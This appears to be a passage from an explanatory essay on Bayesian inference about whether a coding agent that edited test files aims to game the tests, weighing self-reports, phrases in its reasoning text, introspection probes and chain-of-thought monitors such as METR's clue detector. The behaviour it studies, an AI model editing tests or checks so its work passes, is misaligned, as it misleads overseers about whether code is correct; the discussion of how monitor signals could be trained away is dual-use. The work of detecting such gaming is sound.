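$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

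$H$ is the hypothesis that the coding agent aims to pass the tests, and $E$ is something the agent wrote. The numbers below are illustrative assumptions. Suppose an investigator has seen the edit but read nothing the agent wrote, and gives $H$ a probability of 0.20. The other 0.80 covers every alternative, including the possibility that the agent wants correct code and wrongly thinks the check is faulty.

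Asked its aim, the agent says "to make the code correct". Suppose that agents aiming at passing the tests give this answer 95 percent of the time, and other agents 98 percent of the time. Then

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.20}{0.95 \times 0.20 + 0.98 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.190}{0.974} \approx 0.195$$

The answer gives the investigator almost no evidence about whether the agent aims to pass the tests. Any other answer would be more informative, because 5 percent of agents with this aim would give one, compared with 2 percent of agents without it. It would raise the probability that the agent has the aim to about 0.38. These figures assume that training has taught nearly all agents the same reply. If agents with the aim gave that reply only half the time, hearing it would lower the probability to about 0.11.

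Now suppose that the sentence "the grader only runs these tests" appears in the reasoning text of 30 percent of agents that aim at passing the tests and 2 percent of the others. Finding it gives

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.20}{0.30 \times 0.20 + 0.02 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.060}{0.076} \approx 0.79$$

If the sentence is absent, the probability falls only to about 0.15, because 70 percent of the agents with the aim never write it.

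Both results depend on the difference between 30 and 2 percent. If rewards from checking programs had taught every agent to write about the grader, both figures might be 30 percent, and the probability would stay at 0.20 whether or not the sentence appeared. If the figures were 30 and 15 percent, finding the sentence would raise the probability only to about 0.33. Developers could also train the sentence away, so that both kinds of agent wrote it 2 percent of the time. That is easier if the sentence is decorative, because agents could drop it and still edit tests. If agents need the sentence to get to the edit, it is harder to train away, so the investigator has more reason to expect the difference to last.

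Finally, suppose researchers have a validated way of asking the agent whether it is aiming at passing the tests. Agents with the aim say "yes" 60 percent of the time, and other agents say "yes" 5 percent of the time. A "yes" then gives

$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.20}{0.60 \times 0.20 + 0.05 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.12}{0.16} = 0.75$$

and a "no" gives $0.08/0.84 \approx 0.095$. The assumed detection rate is generous, given that Lindsey's models detected about 20 percent of injected concepts. With 20 percent detection and 1 percent false alarms, a "yes" would give about 0.83 and a "no" about 0.17.

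If researchers had validated the method only on injected concepts, it might not work for aims. Agents with the aim might then say "yes" only 5 percent of the time, the same as agents without it, and either answer would leave the probability that the agent has the aim at 0.20. An investigator who thinks the method is as likely as not to carry over to aims should average the two detection rates, which gives 32.5 percent. A "yes" then raises the probability to about 0.62, and a "no" lowers it to about 0.15. If the agent says "yes" whenever something about its state is unusual, the false alarm rate could reach 40 percent, and a "yes" would raise the probability only to about 0.27.

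### Counting the same line twice

"The grader only runs these tests" could be both a step toward the edit and a report of the state that led to it. An investigator who accepts both readings should still count the line only once. As a step, it is 15 times as common among agents with the aim (30 percent against 2). Counting it again as a report, with the ratio of 12 that a "yes" has (60 percent against 5), would use the same evidence twice. The two ratios together would take the probability from 0.20 to about 0.98.

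Counting the line as separate evidence under each reading would be a mistake, because the agent wrote it only once. The investigator needs to know how often agents with and without the aim write the line. Those rates, 30 and 2 percent, already include every way the aim could lead to the line, and the two readings are different explanations of the same ratio.

If the agent also says "yes" when asked about its aim, that is a second observation, and the figure of 0.98 would be right if having written the line made no difference to the agent's answer. But an agent can reread its own reasoning. If any agent with that line in its input would say "yes" 90 percent of the time, whatever its aim, the "yes" would add nothing and the probability would stay at 0.79. The investigator could avoid this by deleting the line from a copy of the conversation and asking there. The copy would still have any aim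 stored in the weights, but it would not have passed through the state in which the agent wrote the line, so asking it is a better test of a lasting aim than of what happened just before the edit.

An experiment that alters the line also provides new evidence, mainly about what caused the edit. A large effect may count against a settled aim. If the agent leaves the test file alone whenever someone replaces the line, the edit depended on a sentence the agent might easily not have written. An agent that edits the file whatever its reasoning text contains looks more like one that aims to pass the tests.

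### Steps that do not follow

Reasoning text can be useful for monitoring even when it is unfaithful, though people often conclude otherwise from studies of unfaithful reasoning. METR gave models mathematics problems that they had failed ten times out of ten, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer showed that a model had used the clue. Another model, o3, read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and judged whether there had been one. It detected 99.3 percent of the cases in which a model had used a clue, and correctly ruled out a clue in 96.2 percent of the cases in which a model had solved a problem without one. It did about as well at detecting clues that the models could work out without writing anything, although the reasoning text often failed to acknowledge these.

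METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and the prompt may also have made them mention the clues more. A detector this accurate also raises many false alarms when the behavior is rare. If one run in a thousand involved a clue, only about one in forty flagged runs would be a real case. The detector would still be useful for choosing which runs to inspect.

The opposite mistake is to trust a text because it affects what the model does. The agent could edit the file because of a false belief about the grader, which might also run hidden tests.

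An accurate self-report may not come from introspection. Before Atkinson and colleagues trained their Qwen models on any character's tastes, all but the smallest described their own choices better than chance. The researchers suggest that common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions. Investigators would most want accurate self-reports when training has given a model a preference that common sense would not predict, but accuracy based on common sense should disappear in those cases.

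A causal link is not enough for introspection either, since a simple detector could trigger an accurate sentence. Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether the model also uses the detected state as information about its own processing, for instance to hedge or adjust its confidence. The coding agent might do something like this if it noticed that it was favoring a passing score, then warned the user or rechecked its repair.

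A denial does not show that a state is absent, since even a validated method fails to detect an aim in some agents that have it. Contradictory answers don't show absence either. Perez and Long imagine a parrot that says both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain". The parrot may well feel pain, though its words are no evidence of it.

If a model's reasoning text leaves something out, an investigator can learn more about the omission by running the model again. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* took 128 samples per question from small models that had received a hint. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, one Gemma model had a close to 0.9 chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 reasoning texts, so a single text that left it out was often just incomplete. Taking more samples made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata.

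The same could happen with the line about the grader. Suppose the investigator runs the agent on the task 16 times and the line never appears. If every agent that aims at passing the tests writes the line in 30 percent of its runs, the probability that this agent has that aim falls from 0.20 to about 0.001. But if half of these agents write it in 60 percent of their runs and the other half never do, the average is still 30 percent, yet the probability falls only to about 0.15, and further runs would hardly lower it.

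One passage is also not enough to infer a lasting aim. "I just need the tests to pass" might express a momentary judgment or a supposition that the agent is exploring.

The figure of 0.79 applies to a lasting aim only if the 30 and 2 percent come from agents whose choices researchers have already compared across many tasks. Even then, the agent's later behavior can soon outweigh the sentence. For example, agents with the aim might edit the tests in half of the tasks that give them a reason to, and other agents in 5 percent. If the agent then leaves the tests alone in three more such tasks, the probability falls from 0.79 to about 0.35, and after ten it is below 0.01.
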